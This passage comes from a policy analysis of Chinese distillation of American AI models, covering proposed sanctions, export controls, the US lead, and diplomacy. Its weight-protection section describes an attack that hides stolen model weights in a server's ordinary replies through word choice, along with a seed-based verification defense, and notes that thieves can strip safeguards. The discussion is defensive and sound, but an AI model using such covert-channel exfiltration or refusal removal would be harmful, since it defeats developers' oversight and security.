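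The second amendment makes Lambert's concern more realistic. Because the bill would make its list of distillers public, a start-up that downloaded a listed company's model would have trouble claiming ignorance in a trade secret case. IAPS intended the amendment for sanctions, and a court might not extend it to private lawsuits, but a cautious lawyer could still advise the start-up against using the model.

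There is also a security argument for discouraging the use of distilled models. Wildeford and Bearman note that several AI companies decide whether to release a model partly by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available. If a Chinese model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards is already available, an American model with the same abilities seems to add less danger, and the American company may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

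However, rules that make it harder to use the Chinese model in the United States would barely change this calculation, because the model would remain online. Preventing the original extraction might have a larger effect.

A narrow definition would avoid much of the harm to researchers. CNAS wants any emergency order to cover only large-scale, unauthorized extraction from US systems for a foreign adversary, so that it does not restrict legitimate research. Such an order would not cover Nvidia's use of published Chinese models or a professor's small experiment with Claude.

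Maldonado warns in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that a badly drafted law could criminalize standard academic benchmarking, in which researchers send many similar questions to several models and compare the answers. It could also stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continued without penalty. Even a well-drafted law would protect researchers only from the government. Providers write their own terms and decide what their detection systems flag, so they can close a researcher's account even if the work doesn't meet CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation.

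### Dependence and the value of a lead

In Interconnects, Lambert relays a different argument against cutting off Chinese companies, made by Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital. If these companies rely on distillation to stay near the frontier, they will never learn the techniques they need to overtake American developers. Cutting them off would increase the American lead for a while but force them to learn those techniques.

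Some observers do describe such a dependence. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models and says step-by-step reasoning is the ability their developers most want to copy. The Fudan researcher urged Chinese companies to give up "shortcuts," which is much the same change that Xu fears American policy would force on them.

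But Xu's argument depends on distillation replacing a company's own research, and there is little sign that it does. DeepSeek developed R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, and Zhipu claims large gains from a new model design. Toner told the Senate that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, help China follow American companies closely at least as much as distillation does. If American developers cut them off, companies that already do their own research would lose a useful supplement and might learn little that they weren't already learning.

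Lambert compares the issue to the debate over chips, where critics also warned that restrictions would push China to build its own industry. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and CNAS describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing, which so far counts against the critics. But making chips requires factories and specialized machines, while training methods spread through papers and employees who change jobs, so Chinese companies could replace American model outputs sooner than American chips.

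A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that cutting off outputs increases a rival's lag from $g_0$ to $g_1$ months, but the rival then improves faster than the leader by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The lag returns to its old level after

$$t = \frac{g_1 - g_0}{\varepsilon}$$

months. IAPS cites a British government estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind in the spring. If the lag grew to 12 months and the rival then improved 10 percent faster than the leader, the United States would keep some benefit for 40 months. If the rival improved 30 percent faster, the benefit would last only 13 months.

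Wildeford and Bearman argue that a lead matters most in the next few years because AI increasingly helps build better AI. A country that is ahead can use its models to extend its lead, but distillation gives a country that is behind better models with which to do the same kind of development. MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

Toner noted in April that the heads of the leading American companies expected AI to match human experts in many fields within two to five years. If they are right, a benefit lasting 40 months would cover much of the period that matters. The British government estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, so an eight-month lag would now mean a fourfold rather than a twofold difference in capability.

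Xu's argument becomes stronger if progress slows, or if AI speeds up research less than these companies expect. A temporary lead would then be worth less, and a more independent Chinese industry could matter for decades. Those who expect rapid progress therefore have good reason to accept the long-term risk, if the restrictions cause a delay.

Restrictions might also give American officials a more accurate view of China's abilities. Wildeford and Bearman warn that distilled models can make Chinese companies look more independently capable than they are. They compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missile production.

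### Protecting model weights

Restrictions on outputs do not stop anyone from stealing the model itself. Toner told the Senate that companies broadly regard the weights of frontier models as their most important intellectual property to protect, because a thief would get the finished model without the staff, time or money needed to train it.

| | Someone who steals the weights | Someone who collects outputs |
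|---|---|---|
| Model obtained | The original, ready to run | A student, after training |
| Chips needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to train and run a student |
| Hidden reasoning | All of it, for any prompt | Whatever they can extract |
| Token probabilities | All of them | Few or none |
| Safeguards | The thief can omit the filters and train away refusals | The student's developer decides what to add |
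| The developer's next model | Requires another theft | Available as soon as they can get an account |

A thief could also distill the stolen model without an account, a usage cap or monitoring. A successful theft would therefore defeat most of the developer's protections for that model's outputs, whereas a distillation campaign leaves the weights as secure as before.

Distillers, unlike thieves, get access to new models as developers release them. Distillation is also much easier and more common than theft. Toner lists several recent thefts from AI companies, including internal discussions from OpenAI, chip secrets from Google, and four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. The list does not include a frontier model's weights.

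Stolen weights could leave a data center through the same channel as the answers that distillers collect. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken control of a server running a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies by changing which words it uses. If the model occupies $S$ gigabytes, the server sends out $B$ gigabytes a day and the attacker can use a share $\rho$ of that traffic for hidden data, the theft takes

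$$t = \frac{S}{\rho B}$$

days. A model of 1,000 gigabytes could leave in one day if the server sent 1,000 gigabytes a day and the attacker could use all of it.

The researchers' defense has a separate, trusted machine check the replies. Language models choose words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value, or seed, that the developer can record. With the same seed, the trusted machine can calculate each word the model should have chosen. Hardware differences cause small variations, which leave the attacker a little room to hide data. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the defense cut the usable share below 0.5 percent, which would extend the theft from one day to more than 200. Stealing a three-terabyte model would take more than 600 days, by which time the developer would probably have replaced it.

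This defense covers only one route, and Rinberg and colleagues note that attackers could also steal backups or break into the systems where developers build their models. Toner cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, which found many improvements that frontier companies could make immediately and others that would take years of investment.

Toner warns against moving staff from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks, to preventing distillation. A company doesn't have to choose between the two when one measure helps with both. But some spending helps with only one, and in those cases the company should spend its next dollar where it prevents the larger expected loss.

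Suppose that the theft of a model's weights would cost a company $20 billion, and that spending $50 million more on security would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 3 percent to 2 percent, preventing an expected loss of $200 million. If spending the same $50 million on detecting distillers would prevent $100 million in losses, the company should protect the weights first. After the easy security improvements are made, another $50 million might reduce the chance of theft by only 0.2 percentage points, worth $40 million, and detection would be the better investment. The companies had probably not reached that point in 2024, since RAND found many security improvements they could make immediately.

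The United States has abandoned a specific export control on frontier model weights while Congress considers controlling access to the models' outputs. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster. The removal probably makes little difference to the risk of theft, because thieves would not have applied for a license.

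### Trade and safety talks with China

The United States would risk losing Chinese cooperation it needs if it punished distillation. It wants a reliable supply of critical minerals, and the two governments have been preparing talks on AI safety. IAPS expected export controls to be on the agenda when President Trump visited China in May, so American officials might have to raise distillation while negotiating over the chips that make it useful.

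Supporters of sanctions can argue that waiting for a quiet moment would mean waiting indefinitely, since some meeting or trade deadline is always approaching. Delay also weakens the threat, because Chinese companies have less reason to stop distilling if they expect Washington to give up sanctions in exchange for a trade concession. Maldonado adds that companies with state support may tolerate sanctions and keep distilling, in which case the United States would strain diplomatic relations for little benefit.

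Talks, unlike sanctions, could get Chinese developers to agree to test their models for dangerous abilities and add strong safeguards before publishing the weights. The United States could check part of this by testing the published models. Because safeguards are easy to remove from an open-weight model, the agreement would also have to cover which models companies may publish.

Mistrust makes such an agreement harder to reach. Xiao Qian, a Chinese policy scholar quoted by ASIS International, described a "hardening view in Washington" on China's AI industry and said it influences policy whether or not the evidence fully supports it. The US government could answer part of that criticism by publishing more of its evidence.

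The administration has so far been more willing to risk a dispute over chips than over distillation. It imposed the November rule, which affects many Chinese companies at once, but does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distilling. These priorities are reasonable if the chip rule causes more delay than penalties for distillation would.

Relations with other countries also matter because resellers operate through them. Maldonado points out that the United States has no diplomatic framework for a joint response with its allies. CNAS wants the State Department to press countries that host resellers, such as Singapore, to act against them. Singapore is also one of the five countries that now need a US license for advanced chips. Washington would therefore be asking Singapore to police access to American models while restricting its access to American chips, though it could offer easier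 chip licensing in return.
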